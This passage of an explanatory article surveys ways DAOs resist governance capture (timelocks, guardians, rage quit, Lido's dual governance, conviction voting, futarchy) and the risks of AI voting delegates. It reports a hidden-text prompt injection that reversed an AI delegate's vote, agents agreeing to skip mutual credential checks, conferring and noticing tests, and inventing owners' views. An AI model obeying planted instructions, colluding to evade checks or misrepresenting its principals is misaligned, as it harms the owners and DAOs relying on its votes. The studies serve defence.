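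The rule also makes it easier to block a good proposal at the last minute. An opponent could hide their intentions by voting in favor early, then switch to voting against. Lido's *Moving To Two-Phase Voting* accepts this risk because suddenly passing a sabotage proposal would be far worse for the DAO than blocking a routine one.

Lido lets authorized committees start motions on routine business, which pass after 72 hours unless holders of 0.5 percent of all LDO, its governance token, object. This spares token holders frequent votes, but the safeguard again depends on somebody reading the motions.

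### Guardians who can only cancel

A guardian is a small group or contract with the power to veto, pause or delay what a token vote has decided. The naming system ENS has a Security Council of eight people, any four of whom can cancel a proposal during the timelock. alextnetto.eth's proposal *Security Council* created it because the DAO was increasingly vulnerable to attacks aimed at draining its treasury. ENS's *Security Council* lists grounds for a veto, including malicious intent, a breach of the ENS constitution, and approval by voters with a direct financial incentive to vote against the DAO's interests.

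Four dishonest members couldn't send themselves the treasury, because the council can't propose or amend anything. They could still paralyze the DAO by canceling every proposal, including one to dismiss them. That is a good reason to give such a council an expiry date that doesn't depend on a vote. At ENS, once two years have passed, anyone can run a function that ends the council's power.

The ENS DAO almost lost its veto on 24 July 2026, when the Security Council's mandate was due to expire. avsa.eth's *Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)* asked token holders to extend the mandate, arguing that the treasury was still large compared with the active voting power. The proposal lost by 3.86 million votes to 1.14 million, according to ENS's vote record (2026). ENS co-founder Nick Johnson cast the deciding votes, according to The Defiant's *ENS Community Member Proposes Dissolving DAO After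 Founder Blocks Security Council Renewal*. One delegate wrote that the DAO "looks like it has been captured" and accused the company ENS Labs of moving to control its operations, treasury and council at once.

Johnson then submitted a proposal to hand the veto to a newly elected council of eight (The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council*). The DAO approved it, and ENS (2026) introduced the new members on 20 July, four days before the old mandate ran out.

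The election and the uninterrupted veto are evidence against the delegate's reading. But the delegate was right that votes were concentrated, since one large holder could decide whether the guardians stayed. A council that token holders appoint is a good defense against someone who buys a majority this week, but a poor one against someone who keeps a majority for two years and can then choose the next council.

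Another way to restrain guardians is to let them act only once. In Lido's CircuitBreaker design, once a committee pauses a contract, it immediately loses the power to pause that contract again until a vote restores it. The pause also ends automatically after a set time.

### Moloch's rage quit

An exit right lets each member decide what counts as an attack, whereas a veto leaves that decision to a few people. The best-known version comes from Moloch, a DAO that began funding work on Ethereum in 2019. Its members hold shares that they can't sell, and newcomers need the members' approval to join. In the original design, a proposal that passes can take effect only after a seven-day grace period. During that time, any member who didn't vote for it can "rage quit", which means destroying their shares in exchange for a proportional part of the treasury.

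Suppose the hypothetical DAO adopted this rule but kept its tradable tokens. With 1,000 tokens and $50,000 in the treasury, holders could exchange each token for $50. They would no longer sell to the newcomer for $10, so the gap between the token price and the value of the assets would close. A newcomer who won a hostile vote could not take the $50 per token that departing members had already withdrawn.

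The protection covers only members who leave in time. If the 100 regular voters quit and the silent holders do nothing, the voters take out $5,000 and the newcomer controls the other $45,000. The newcomer's 101 tokens would have cost at least $5,050, five times as much as before, but the attack would still be profitable.

Rage quit works the same way whether the majority is made up of people, bots or identical assistants, so nobody has to test who is human or judge motives. It works badly where the thing worth controlling can't be divided. A member who leaves a naming system, for example, can take a share of the cash but not of the system that gives the names their value.

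### How Lido's depositors can delay a vote

The people who can leave Moloch are its voters, but most of the money at Lido belongs to depositors, who have no vote. They hand over ETH and receive stETH, a token they can later exchange for their ETH plus rewards. LDO holders vote on the code and settings that control those deposits, and Lido acknowledges that LDO holders could misuse this power to benefit themselves and harm depositors. Lido managed over a quarter of all staked ETH in 2025, according to The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power*.

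A fixed timelock would not give depositors enough time to escape. Ethereum processes all such withdrawals through one queue with limited capacity, so a large exit can take weeks or even months, as Lido's *Dual Governance: An Overview* explains. Dual governance, which Lido adopted in 2025, makes the delay depend on how many depositors object:

1. **Waiting.** After LDO holders approve a change that affects the deposits, it waits at least three days. If few depositors object, anyone can carry it out 24 hours later.
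2. **Objecting.** Depositors who object place their stETH in an escrow contract. It keeps earning rewards there, and they can take it back after five hours.
3. **Blocking.** Once the escrow holds more than 1 percent of all stETH, no pending proposal can take effect for between 5 and 45 days. LDO holders can use this time to cancel the proposal and negotiate.
4. **Winding down.** If they don't cancel it and the delay runs out, three more days follow in which further objections can restart the block. After that there is a window of five hours in which the proposal can take effect.
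5. **Leaving.** If the escrow still holds more than 10 percent of all stETH after 45 days, the objectors rage quit together. Nothing can take effect until all their stETH has become ETH again, plus seven days.

After a rage quit, objectors' ETH stays locked for another 60 to 180 days in a contract that LDO holders don't control, according to Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance*. The lock deters people from triggering repeated rage quits just to halt the DAO. Depositors who use the ordinary withdrawal queue don't face this delay.

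### A worked example of the delay

sam, pshe and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Governance mechanism design*, make the delay grow in a straight line between the two thresholds. If *R* is the share of stETH in the escrow, in percent, the delay in days is

5 + 40 × (*R* − 1) / 9, for *R* between 1 and 10.

At 1 percent this gives 5 days, at 2 percent about 9.4, at 5.5 percent 25, and at 10 percent 45.

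Suppose a proposal enters the waiting period on day 0 and, with no objections, could take effect on day 4. On day 2, objections in escrow pass 1 percent, which blocks the proposal until day 7. On day 5, objections reach 5.5 percent, which extends the delay to 25 days from day 2, so the block lasts until day 27. After the three days of winding down, the proposal can take effect on day 30 at the earliest.

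The delay also shrinks if objections fall. If the two sides agree on day 12 and objections drop to 2 percent, the required delay becomes 9.4 days, which have already passed, so the winding down starts at once. A new proposal restarts the count, so LDO holders can't wait until the delay is nearly over and then submit something worse.

### Where dual governance depends on people

Two outside teams tested these numbers before the launch. 20squares analyzed the incentives with game theory, and CollectifDAO simulated how depositors might behave. Lido's *Dual Governance: Analytic's note on parameters values* summarizes both analyses. 20squares concluded that the system mostly works as intended against obviously malicious proposals, but was less certain about proposals with unclear consequences. CollectifDAO found the 1 and 10 percent thresholds suitable, provided enough depositors take part.

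That condition is hard to meet because much stETH sits with exchanges and custodians or in other contracts, and its owners can't object until they move it to their own wallets. In the simulations, a rage-quit threshold above about 12.5 percent was hard to reach if these slow holders took up to 30 days to act. Depositors who spot a bad proposal early may also prefer to withdraw, which protects them but removes stETH that could have blocked the proposal for everyone else. And if many people rush to object at once, congestion on Ethereum can make objecting expensive.

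The short lock in the escrow is convenient for honest objectors, but CollectifDAO warned that it leaves room for bribes to change the outcome late in the delay, and suggested considering a lock of days rather than hours. 20squares also wanted the mechanism to be mainly a last resort, to avoid long periods of limbo. Lido's analysts replied that negotiation was one of its approved purposes and that some limbo was acceptable. They have a point, since if depositors could only leave, the system would punish an honest mistake as severely as an attack.

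Dual governance also relies on committees. One can pause withdrawals if someone finds a serious bug, but a rage quit can't finish while withdrawals are paused, and the DAO can't carry out a repair until the rage quit finishes. To break this deadlock, Lido's *LIP-28* set up a Tiebreaker Committee with three groups, representing builders, validator operators and the wider Ethereum community. Two of the three must agree before it can carry out a blocked proposal. Five of the seven signers on an Emergency Committee can switch dual governance off and return full control to LDO holders, so the rules that protect depositors from token holders also depend on those signers.

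The Emergency Committee's power was due to end on 20 June 2026. Lido's *Extend Dual Governance Emergency Protection for one additional year* proposed keeping it until June 2027, partly because AI-assisted auditing tools were finding more flaws in code that had already passed reviews. Researchers had reported weaknesses in Lido's own software, though nobody had exploited them. Better bug-finding by AI is a sensible reason to keep an emergency power, but it could also become a reason to keep it indefinitely, because the tools will go on improving.

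Lido's V3 whitepaper describes separate vaults whose users can opt out of the DAO's governance if someone captures it. They don't have to recruit 10 percent of all depositors first.

### Support that grows with time

Conviction voting, one of eight voting schemes that Xia and colleagues cite from a survey of DAOs, gives more weight to support the longer it lasts. Proposals have no deadline. Members place tokens behind the ones they like, and a proposal passes when its accumulated weight reaches a threshold, which is usually higher for larger payments. If *x* tokens have backed a proposal for *t* days, their weight is

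*x* × (1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*)),

where *h* is the half-life, the number of days it takes to reach half the full weight. Members who move their tokens to another proposal start again from zero there, while their weight behind the old one fades.

With a half-life of three days and a threshold of 60, a buyer who puts 101 tokens behind a proposal gains only 0.18 of a vote in the first 11 minutes, the time the attacker at Neutron had. Tokens from a flash loan gain no weight. This protects against sudden purchases better than a balance snapshot, which counts tokens in full even if someone bought them just before it.

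The rule does much less against a patient buyer. An AI agent with 61 tokens passes its proposal after about 18 days, and one with 80 tokens needs six. An agent with 59 tokens never succeeds, however long it waits.

The regular voters, with 100 tokens combined, need only four days if they all stay with one proposal. If they switch every three days, each new proposal stalls at 50. A busy person can back a proposal and forget about it, so waiting is as easy for them as for the agent. People are at a disadvantage when something changes, because someone has to notice the agent's proposal during those 18 days and organize a response. Simple versions of conviction voting count only support, so the regular voters couldn't stop the agent by voting no. A DAO that uses these versions needs a separate way for voters to object.

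Waiting carries a financial risk for agents as well as people, because their tokens can lose value while they are committed to a pending proposal. Vote escrow, which gives more votes to holders who lock their tokens for longer, has a similar limit, because it favors anyone able to wait, human or not.

### A cap on the agents' share

Conviction voting treats agents and people alike, but a cap that Xia and colleagues call "bounded influence" would limit agents to a fraction τ of the total voting power. No DAO enforces this cap. To do so, a DAO would have to know which accounts belong to agents and decide what counts as the total voting power.

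The formula counts all voting power, whether or not the holders use it. Suppose the hypothetical DAO sets τ at 20 percent, which allows agents up to 200 of its 1,000 tokens. The 150 assistants built on the same model satisfy this condition. But when the regular voters cast their usual 100 votes, the assistants cast 60 percent of all votes and win whenever they agree.

The cap would have to apply to the votes cast. With 100 votes from people, agents could then have at most 25 of 125, so each of the 150 assistants' votes would count as one sixth of a vote. That would keep people in charge, but it would give every agent's owner a reason to pass the agent off as a person. If 100 of the 150 assistants passed as people, the DAO would record 200 votes from people and 50 from agents. That is exactly the limit, so all 150 assistants' votes would count in full.

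The cap also penalizes owners who use an assistant to cast the vote they would have cast anyway. Xia and colleagues don't think software alone can enforce the condition. They treat it as a goal for incentive design and ask whether any voting rule can keep the agents' share down. They also list collusion between agents to manipulate governance as a threat, and call it "completely unexplored".

### Limits on an agent's own wallet

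An owner knows which agent is theirs, so they can limit it without a test that distinguishes humans from agents. A smart-contract wallet can give an agent a session key, a temporary key with its own rules. The rules might cap spending, list the contracts the agent may use and set an expiry date. An owner who wants help with trading but not with governance can leave voting contracts off the list.

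In the hypothetical DAO, an agent with 20 tokens bought 81 more at $10 each and took control. With a spending cap of $100 a week, the agent could have bought only ten tokens a week and would have needed nine weeks to buy them all. If the key had expired after four weeks, the agent would have stopped at 60 tokens, and the owner would have had several chances to notice.

Xia and colleagues require that a forbidden action remain impossible even when an agent combines several allowed actions. This is hard to guarantee. They cite an audit of one such wallet design, in which the security firm Quantstamp found two serious flaws. One let an agent's key bypass its spending limit and drain the account. The other gave all session keys the same permissions instead of separate ones. Xia and colleagues know of no tools that can formally prove such combinations of rules safe, and none of the permission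 standards they compared was final.

A cap is therefore a useful barrier, but owners shouldn't rely on it alone. Blockchain transactions can't be undone, so it matters that the wallet checks each one beforehand. Algithami also proposes a standard record of these checks, which would let others verify that a wallet had enforced its rules.

For a DAO, the larger problem is that each agent's owner sets the limits, and an attacker will leave them out. The limits also apply to each wallet separately. If 81 agents each buy one token for $10, none comes near a cap of $100, but together they have bought as much as the single agent did.

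### What a registry can tell a DAO

A registry could help a DAO find out who is behind an agent. ERC-8004, the draft Ethereum standard, has separate registries for agents' identities, their reputations and checks on their work. Xia and colleagues rate its verifiability as low, because it relies on statements made outside the blockchain. A rival standard, ERC-8126, adds zero-knowledge proofs and a risk score from 0 to 100, but the two don't share a format. Neither prevents one operator from registering many agents.

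Registration is also voluntary. An honest operator might sign up so that others can report a fault or check the agent's record, but someone planning a takeover has no reason to. A DAO could accept votes only from registered accounts, but then its human members would have to register as people, which brings back the difficulties of proof of personhood.

Even registered agents may not check one another properly. In a test described by Xia and colleagues, AI agents that were supposed to verify each other's credentials sometimes agreed to skip the step. A contract that rejects any vote without a valid credential would be safer than an instruction to the agents, because it would apply the check regardless of what they said to each other.

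The table shows how these designs fare against four ways of gaining a majority. A balance snapshot already stops flash loans, so the table's "borrowed votes" include votes from ordinary loans that last for days.

| | Borrowed votes | Bought votes | Patient accumulation | Agents voting alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelock | may outlast the loan, but the result stands | time to respond before money moves | time to respond, though the holder can win again | time to respond, if anyone sees a problem |
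| Guardian | can cancel the result | can cancel the result | works until the majority chooses the guardians | works only if the guardians recognize harm |
| Rage quit | saves those who leave in time | also raises the price of tokens | saves those who leave in time | saves those who leave in time |
| Dual governance | depositors can delay and leave | depositors can delay and leave | depositors can delay and leave | works unless depositors' assistants also think alike |
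| Conviction voting | stops flash loans, weakens short loans | stops last-minute purchases | little effect above the threshold | little effect if their support lasts |
| Cap on agents' votes | no effect on human borrowers | no effect on human buyers | limits only agents the DAO can identify | works only if the DAO can identify them |
| Wallet limits | owner can forbid borrowing | owner can cap purchases | slows one agent until the owner renews its key | little effect, since each can stay within its limit |
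| Agent registry | no direct effect | no direct effect | may reveal an honest agent's operator | may reveal a shared operator, if all register honestly |

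## Can AI delegates and prediction markets strengthen human control?

Timelocks, vetoes and exit rights work only if somebody notices a bad proposal in time. Few token holders read proposals closely, and generative AI makes it easy to flood forums with even more text. Supporters of AI delegates argue that people now need their own AI to keep up. Vitalik Buterin has made this argument in detail, but he opposes putting an AI in charge.

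### Buterin's alternative to an AI in charge

Buterin wrote in September 2025 that if a single AI handed out a DAO's money, people would plant jailbreaks "in as many places as they can". A jailbreak is text that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. He preferred an open market where developers offer competing models, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”*. Anyone could demand a spot check of a model, and a human jury would judge it with help from language models.

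His essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* had described a similar division of labor earlier that year. AI models make many decisions, and people carefully judge a small sample of those decisions. The models that best match the people's judgments gain the most influence, so people set the goal without having to make most of the decisions themselves.

Under this design an attacker can't win by fooling one known model, and rival developers have a financial reason to expose each other's faults. But a small sample is unlikely to catch a rare disaster. If the models approve 1,000 grants, ten of them fraudulent, and the jury examines 50 at random, it has about a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one of the ten. The right to demand a check therefore matters, but somebody has to be suspicious enough to use it.

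In February 2026 Buterin proposed giving each person an agent that would learn from its owner's writing, conversations and stated values, vote on routine matters, and ask the owner when it was unsure or the decision was important. According to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*, he argued that ordinary delegation disempowers people because they lose their influence once they choose a delegate. Separate "public conversation agents" would summarize debates and look for common ground.

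The plan also covers decisions that involve secrets, such as pay or legal disputes. A person's agent would examine the confidential documents inside a trusted execution environment or through multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result without showing each other their data. *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (Buterin, 2026) describes this agent as an "LLM shadow" that enters a box, sees the secrets and can send out only its decision. Large groups could then decide matters that they now leave to a few trusted people.

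To filter out poor proposals, agents would bet on whether each one would be accepted and earn money if they were right (Rodrigues (2026), in *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance*). This rewards contributions that voters approve, which are not always good. A bloc large enough to decide the vote could also profit by betting on its own proposal.

### Does an agent know when to ask?

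Buterin's plan needs an agent that recognizes when its owner's views don't settle a question. Suppose an owner has said she wants the DAO to spend less and to take security more seriously, and a proposal would double the budget for code audits. Either vote fits what she said, so the agent should ask her.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current frontier models systematically fail to distinguish cases where a person's stated preferences settle a choice from cases where they don't. An agent built on one of these models may make a decision its owner never authorized and present it as the owner's wish. A system that combines many people's views can also report a consensus that doesn't exist.

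A DAO member could avoid this by taking the choice away from the agent. Her wallet could require her signature for any proposal that moves more than a set share of the treasury, changes the voting rules or replaces an administrator. At Neutron, such a rule would have flagged the hostile proposal because of its commands, however harmless the description looked, but it would also interrupt members more often.

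### Feeling represented and being represented

Owners may not notice when an agent misrepresents them. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people in the UK help build agents to represent their views on household energy. Participants filled in a survey, corrected their agent's description of them in an interview of about an hour, and tested its answers. Participants and agents then separately answered the same questions about five situations, including smart charging for electric cars.

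Most participants thought their agents represented them well, and some felt the agents expressed their preferences better than they could themselves. But when the people and their agents answered separately, their answers showed only mixed agreement. The agents were also more decisive than the people, and more like one another. Fell argues that taking part in the design can be an "overtrust engine", because people trust what they helped to make. Twelve people are too few for a reliable error rate, and none of the questions concerned a DAO. The study is still a good reason not to treat an owner's satisfaction as proof of an agent's accuracy, which Event Horizon planned to do.

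Agents have also spent real money on people's behalf. In June 2026, residents of a month-long "popup village" in California created 82 AI personas to divide $10,000 among 35 proposals, according to Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*. In each of ten rounds, the participating personas estimated how much value more money would add to each proposal, and a program combined the estimates to allocate $1,000. The funded proposals included a sauna, a trauma-imaging study and a hat made from fishing nets.

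One owner said that the persona voted "pretty much how I would have", while another corrected a vote. Nobody asked the owners to confirm the final allocation before the system recorded it. Elsewhere in the village, agents invented personal details about their owners and credited them with ideas they never had. Cosmos Institute concludes that owners need ways to authorize, inspect, correct and withdraw decisions made in their name. It also worries that people who read fewer proposals and hear fewer opposing arguments will lose practice in forming judgments and become less able to tell whether their agents are voting well.

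*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes a larger test, which used choices Brazilians made during the 2022 presidential election. Volunteers chose between pairs of policies drawn from the 67 in the two main candidates' programs. Six language models were trained on some of these choices and then predicted others. They did better than a rule that assumes everyone always supports the policies of the candidate on their side, so the models had learned something about individuals beyond their party. Newer models should do better, since the six included GPT-3.5 and others from the same period.

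AI delegates may be least accurate for people in minorities, who most need an independent voice. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), which proposes similar agents for company votes, cites research showing that models can predict majority groups better than minorities, and that more information about the individual improves accuracy and reduces bias. A DAO member with unusual views may therefore have to give an agent more private information to be represented as accurately as other members.

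Even a well-informed agent needs to know what representing someone means. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compares models told to follow a person's preferences with models told to serve that person's long-term interests, and gives a case where the two instructions lead to different votes. *DAO-AI*'s agent was told to maximize an organization's long-term growth, which might not be what a token holder who wants to sell next month would choose.

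### How Hall broke his own delegate

An agent that represents its owner faithfully on honest proposals can still fail on dishonest ones. Andrew Hall, whose lab Free Systems researches AI and politics, tested this on shareholder votes, where investors, like DAO members, have too much to read. Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* describes two agents.

Hall built the first with Claude Opus 4.5, using a written account of his views on how companies should be run. He gave it a proposal asking Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The agent recommended voting against it, for the reasons Hall would have given. He then added text to the proposal that people couldn't see but the model could read. The text falsely described the proposal as having wide support from large investors and voting advisers, and instructed the agent to vote in favor, which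 it did.

The second agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, imitated ISS, one of two firms that dominate the market for advice on shareholder votes. With the right instructions it agreed with ISS on more than 90 percent of 35 real proposals, but small changes to the instructions shifted the rate noticeably. Hall then tried to change the agent's answers by making visible edits to the proposals. Such edits easily swayed a baseline model, but most of them failed on the ISS version. It did change its answer on a proposal for a Disney diversity report after he added a section describing the subject as a priority for institutional investors.

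These tests show that the attacks can work, but not how often. Hall reports one successful attack with hidden text and says advanced models often detect such text. An "evaluation framework" would also look out of place in a real shareholder proposal. Still, he needed only about ten minutes to reverse his own delegate's vote, and a DAO attacker could try many versions in private before publishing one.

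Hall concludes that writing proposals will become a form of prompt engineering, with proposers testing their wording on popular models much as websites tune their pages for search engines. Many DAO proposals already contain hints about how to vote. In *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026), several models searched proposal texts for such hints. ChatGPT found them in 46.7 percent of proposals and Llama 3.3 in 27.5 percent, though Llama reviewed a different selection. Most of these hints are no doubt honest, so an agent can't treat every attempt at persuasion as an attack.

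The best protection is probably to have the agent judge a proposal by something its author can't reword. Hall recommends instructions that focus on what a proposal would do and discount assertions about who supports it. DAOs have an advantage because an agent can simulate an on-chain proposal's function calls. An agent that did this before reading the description would be harder to fool than one that read only the text, but the check isn't available for off-chain votes.

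Models can also learn to resist planted instructions. Using data from a 2023 public deliberation in the UK, Gudiño-Rosero found that the instructions' success depended on their rhetoric and on how evenly opinion was split, and that reasoning made the models more resistant. Hall still advises people to treat an AI as one adviser among several, and he doesn't let his own delegate vote unsupervised.

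### When everyone chooses the same delegate

Even if an AI delegate were honest, resistant to tricks and better informed than any of its users, each additional person who switched to it would not always improve the group's decisions. *Liquid Democracy: An Algorithmic Perspective* (Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, 2018) shows why.

In their model, one of two options is correct, and voter *i* chooses it with probability *p*ᵢ. Voters can vote themselves or delegate to an acquaintance who is more likely to be right, and that person can delegate in turn. A delegation rule is local if each voter's decision depends only on the voter's acquaintances and which of them are more competent. For a rule *M* and a network of voters *G*, the gain from delegation is

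gain(*M*, *G*) = *P*(correct with delegation) − *P*(correct if everyone votes directly).

A good rule should meet two conditions:

- **Do no harm.** For any ε > 0, the gain is at least −ε in every sufficiently large network, so any harm from delegation becomes negligible as groups grow.
- **Positive gain.** There is a fixed γ > 0 such that, for every sufficiently large number of voters, at least one network has a gain of γ or more.

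By the theorem, no local rule meets both conditions. If nobody delegates, there is no harm but also no gain. A rule that produces a gain must make voters delegate in some local situations. Each voter sees only a small part of the network, so they can't tell when thousands of others in the same situation are choosing the same person, and they delegate then too. That person's mistake then decides the result, whereas the separate mistakes of thousands of voters would mostly have canceled out.

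For example, if 101 people vote independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If they all delegate to the same model, and it is right 90 percent of the time, so is the group. The group then makes about five times as many mistakes, even though each person's vote is more likely to be right.

Spreading the votes over several models helps if their errors are independent. If users are divided about equally among three models that are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right 97.2 percent of the time. With five models, it is right 99.1 percent of the time, which is better than the people did alone. Buterin doubts there is this much variety. He estimates that there are at most about twenty models, which "really are more like three".

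Other results are more favorable to delegation. In the same paper, Kahng and colleagues found that a non-local rule can meet both conditions if it caps the votes any delegate collects and no voter is almost always right or almost always wrong. *In Defense of Liquid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) replaces the worst possible network with one in which chance determines people's competence and their choice of delegate. It shows that several plausible patterns of delegation very probably do no harm and bring a gain, because they raise average competence without giving anyone too large a share of the votes.

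AI delegates make that last requirement harder to meet. A popular model can serve far more people at once than a human delegate could know. A cap on the votes each delegate may hold would not help much if thousands of separately registered assistants ran on the same model, because the cap would apply to each assistant separately and not to their combined votes.

The theorem doesn't count against all AI delegates. Many DAO votes are about competing interests and have no correct answer, and an assistant that follows its owner's wishes leaves the decision with the owner. The comparison with 101 independent voters may also overstate the accuracy of DAO votes, since a few large holders often decide them. If three voters with equal power are each independently right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right only about 65 percent of the time, so a model that is right 90 percent of the time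 would be a large improvement.

### The power of whoever supplies the model

A company that supplies the model behind many delegates can change how they vote without buying any tokens. Suppose the hypothetical DAO's regular voters favor a proposal by 55 to 45, and the 150 assistants split 75 to 75. The proposal passes by 130 to 120. If a model update makes six assistants switch from yes to no, the proposal fails, with 124 votes for and 126 against. The update would not go through the DAO's forum or timelock, and the supplier might not know that it had changed the result.

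Hall describes how such a market could develop in shareholder voting. If three AI systems controlled 80 percent of the votes, companies and activists would study those systems instead of persuading shareholders. Choosing the instructions would also involve political judgments, as his ISS experiment showed. Switching suppliers may not bring much independence either because, as Buterin points out, developers generally train even open models on the outputs of the leading ones.

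Owners could reduce their dependence by running a fixed version of an open model and comparing any new version with the old one on past proposals before switching. Verifiable computation could also help by letting a member prove that an agreed model produced a vote. This would expose a secretly substituted model but not a bad judgment. Xia and colleagues note that nobody can yet verify a 13-billion-parameter language model against a specification the way one can verify a simple rule-based program.

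Past behavior is also an imperfect guide. Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger* reports that agents in research on voting recommendations and political bias sometimes noticed they were being tested. They also conferred when they weren't supposed to, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the agents really agreed or one model had swayed the others. Buterin's sealed box would make checking even harder, because an owner who sees only the final decision can't tell whether the agent weighed the secret documents sensibly or obeyed an instruction hidden in one of them.

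### Futarchy: two markets instead of a vote

Futarchy avoids some of these problems by replacing the vote on each proposal with a market. The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed it, wanted people to vote on goals and use markets to predict which policies would achieve them. In a DAO the goal is usually a higher token price. A proposal passes if traders expect the token to be worth more with it than without it.

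Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* gives the example of a DAO that pays users excessive rewards. Token holders won't vote to end the rewards, so a contributor proposes cutting them by 70 percent, with a pass threshold of 3 percent. The system opens a PASS market and a FAIL market. The prices below are invented for illustration.

1. **Deposit.** The token trades at $10. A trader deposits $1,000 and receives 1,000 PASS dollars, which become real dollars only if the proposal passes, and 1,000 FAIL dollars, which become real only if it fails.
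2. **Trade.** She believes that the cut would raise the token's value to $11. PASS tokens cost $10.20, so she spends her PASS dollars on 98 of them.
3. **Decision.** Over the trading period, the average price is $10.60 in the PASS market and $10.10 in the FAIL market. The threshold is $10.10 × 1.03, or about $10.40, so the proposal passes.
4. **Settlement.** Her PASS tokens become 98 real tokens, worth $1,078 if she was right and $882 if the price falls to $9. Had the proposal failed, her FAIL dollars would have returned her $1,000.

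The main attraction of prediction markets is that opponents of a bad proposal can profit from stopping it. The newcomer who outvoted the hypothetical DAO's members by 101 to 100 would now have to keep the PASS price up for the whole trading period, and anyone who thought the price too high could sell to the newcomer. In a token vote, by contrast, members who oppose an attack bear the cost themselves and share the benefit with everyone.

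Members still set the goal, but using a token price as that goal leaves out people who depend on the DAO without owning its token, such as depositors. Traders could strongly favor a proposal that took money from depositors and gave it to token holders.

### MetaDAO's record

MetaDAO, which started on the Solana blockchain in 2023, is the best-known attempt to govern by such markets, and it also supplies them to other projects. Shreves counted it among the few governance projects with a sustainable business because it earned money from trading rather than grants. Shreves put the total value of its tokens at $57 million to $59 million in April 2026.

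Its revenue has been less steady than this suggests, falling from $2.52 million in the last quarter of 2025 to $556,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere*, which put its treasury at about $1.25 million. If revenue fell because trading did, there may also be less money available to correct a manipulated price.

Others are copying the approach. Umia, which helps projects launch tokens on Ethereum-compatible blockchains, promises a legal structure that obliges the team to follow the market's decision, which addresses the main weakness of social votes. It also promises a treasury from which the team can take only a fixed monthly allowance.

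These figures don't show whether MetaDAO has made better decisions than a token vote would have, because each proposal either passes or fails, and no one can observe what the other result would have led to. Traders' profits are some evidence that the prices contain information, but a market can predict a price well and still reward a narrow goal.

### Can someone manipulate the markets?

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that people can get harmful proposals passed. Its cases are theoretical, and all arise because traders price the token's expected value if a proposal passes, which can differ from the effect of passing it.

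For instance, a proposal might pass only if good news about it arrives during trading. The PASS price then reflects the good news and hides the risk that everyone took. A supplier who threatens to harm the DAO if the proposal fails can also make paying the supplier look better than refusing. Selling a PASS token means giving up the underlying token if the proposal passes, so holders who dislike a mildly harmful proposal may keep their tokens. That leaves fewer sellers to correct the price.

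To handle news that arrives during trading, the post recommends deciding some proposals at random and settling the markets only in those cases, so that prices reflect what a proposal causes. That would not stop threats or vague promises. The post's author knows of only one defense that could address all the attacks, which is to have reviewers reject vague, abusive or threatening proposals before trading starts. Those reviewers could approve their own malicious proposals and block other proposals, so the DAO would again depend on guardians.

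A reader replied that the danger may be more theoretical than practical. If a DAO approved a payment that took 1 or 2 percent of its value, the reader would expect more such payments and value the token 5 to 10 percent lower. If enough traders thought this way, the proposal would fail. The post's author answered that the same market rule applies to each proposal, so one bad payment doesn't make the next more likely to pass. The reader's point is still persuasive where a payment reveals that insiders control the DAO, because traders then learn something about its future.

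### AI traders with money

AI could make these markets harder to manipulate by supplying more traders who study the proposals. By mid-2026 the best AI forecasters and the best human ones were too close to tell apart, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. One AI service took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance that colds would become half as common by 2040. Its estimate was 7 percent, compared with 8.8 percent from a rival service and 5 to 10 percent from a human expert.

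At that price, even a small DAO's proposals could get a careful reading. AI traders can bet on hundreds of markets a week, and they would look for mispriced proposals because they could profit from correcting the prices. Their scrutiny wouldn't depend on loyalty to the DAO, as a volunteer's does.

The same skill can give an agent capital. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Two million dollars is about a hundred times what control of Neutron cost. He didn't expect to repeat it, because his AI had taken most of the easy profits and others were competing for the rest. A rich AI trader could use its money to hold up the price of a proposal that benefits it. Rival traders would have a reason to bet against the rich trader, but if they ran on similar models, they might all misread the proposal in the same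 way.

Astral Codex Ten suggests skipping the market in such cases. People could ask an AI forecaster directly what effect a proposal would have, an effect no conditional market can measure. This would remove traders' incentive to manipulate prices, but a DAO that acted on the answer would again have to trust a model and its supplier.

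## What can people do after a vote has been captured?

A voting contract carries out whatever the majority decides, so members who lose to a hostile majority need help from people outside the vote. Users can move to a copy of the system, operators can halt it or freeze assets, and courts can order someone to pay or return what they took.

### From Steem to Hive

Steem is a blockchain for blogging. Holders of its STEEM token elect the 20 "witnesses" who run it. In February 2020 Justin Sun, founder of the rival blockchain TRON, bought Steemit, the company behind Steem, and with it a large stake in STEEM. *SoK* puts the stake at 30 percent of the supply, while other accounts put it nearer 20. The witnesses feared a takeover, and on 24 February they changed the software so that these tokens could not be used to vote.

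The Block's *Tron takeover?* reports that Sun got help from the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, which committed more than 42 million tokens' worth of votes on 2 March. Most tokens that exchanges hold belong to customers, who had not deposited them to choose witnesses. Steemit used these votes to replace all 20 witnesses and restore its own voting power. Binance and Huobi denied taking bribes and withdrew their votes, and Steemit's lead blockchain developer resigned (The Block, *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule*, 2020), but Sun still ended up in control.

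His opponents then left and, on 20 March, launched Hive, a new blockchain with a copy of Steem's code, posts and balances, but without Steemit's stake. A split like this is called a hard fork. They didn't need Sun's permission, but they did need people to run the new network, and users and exchanges to treat its token as worth something. In May, Steem's new witnesses seized about $5 million of STEEM from opponents' accounts.

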